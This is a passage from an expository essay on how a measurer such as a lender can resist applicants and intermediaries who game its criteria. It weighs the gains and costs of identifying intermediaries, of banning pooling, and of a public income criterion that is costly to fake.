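The measurer might do better to let intermediaries operate and require them to identify themselves, as the IRS does with paid preparers. Identification helps the measurer see when a pool has grown or when many clients of one firm change in the same way, but it doesn't slow the intermediaries' learning. The measurer also has to examine honest clients to find the few who cheat.

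A strict ban on pooling would hurt people with few connections most, because they could no longer buy the help that others get from friends.

### A public criterion that is costly to fake

All the other remedies except the random draw depend on keeping ahead of M/(nq). A measurer can avoid having to do this by publishing a criterion that people can hardly satisfy without having the quality the measurer cares about. An intermediary then has no hidden criterion to uncover, however many clients it has.

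The lender with the $55,000 cutoff could ask for a year of payroll records instead of recent pay slips. If extra work can then raise an applicant's apparent income by only $500, the lender can lower its public cutoff to $50,500, which nobody who normally earns less than $50,000 can reach. Among applicants who have to work extra hours to qualify, the average shortfall drops from $2,500 to $250 if incomes are evenly spread. Making the criterion harder to fake therefore also reduces what Hikri and Rosenfeld call the social burden, the average cost to qualified people of making sure they pass.

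To do this, the measurer has to collect better evidence and perhaps give up information that is useful but easy to fake. Someone who started a good job three months ago can't show a year of payroll records, so the lender may have to refuse her or find another way to judge her. Long records are also slow to reflect improvements in a person's circumstances. SCHUFA's published score has both problems, since a good payment history takes years to build.

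The calculation assumes that faking is equally hard for everyone. But a few applicants might still be able to raise their apparent income by $5,000 by having a relative's company put them on its payroll. A cutoff of $50,500 would let some of them through without the income they claim. A cutoff of $55,000 would keep them out, but it would also shut out honest applicants who normally earn between $50,000 and $54,500, because they can add at most $500.
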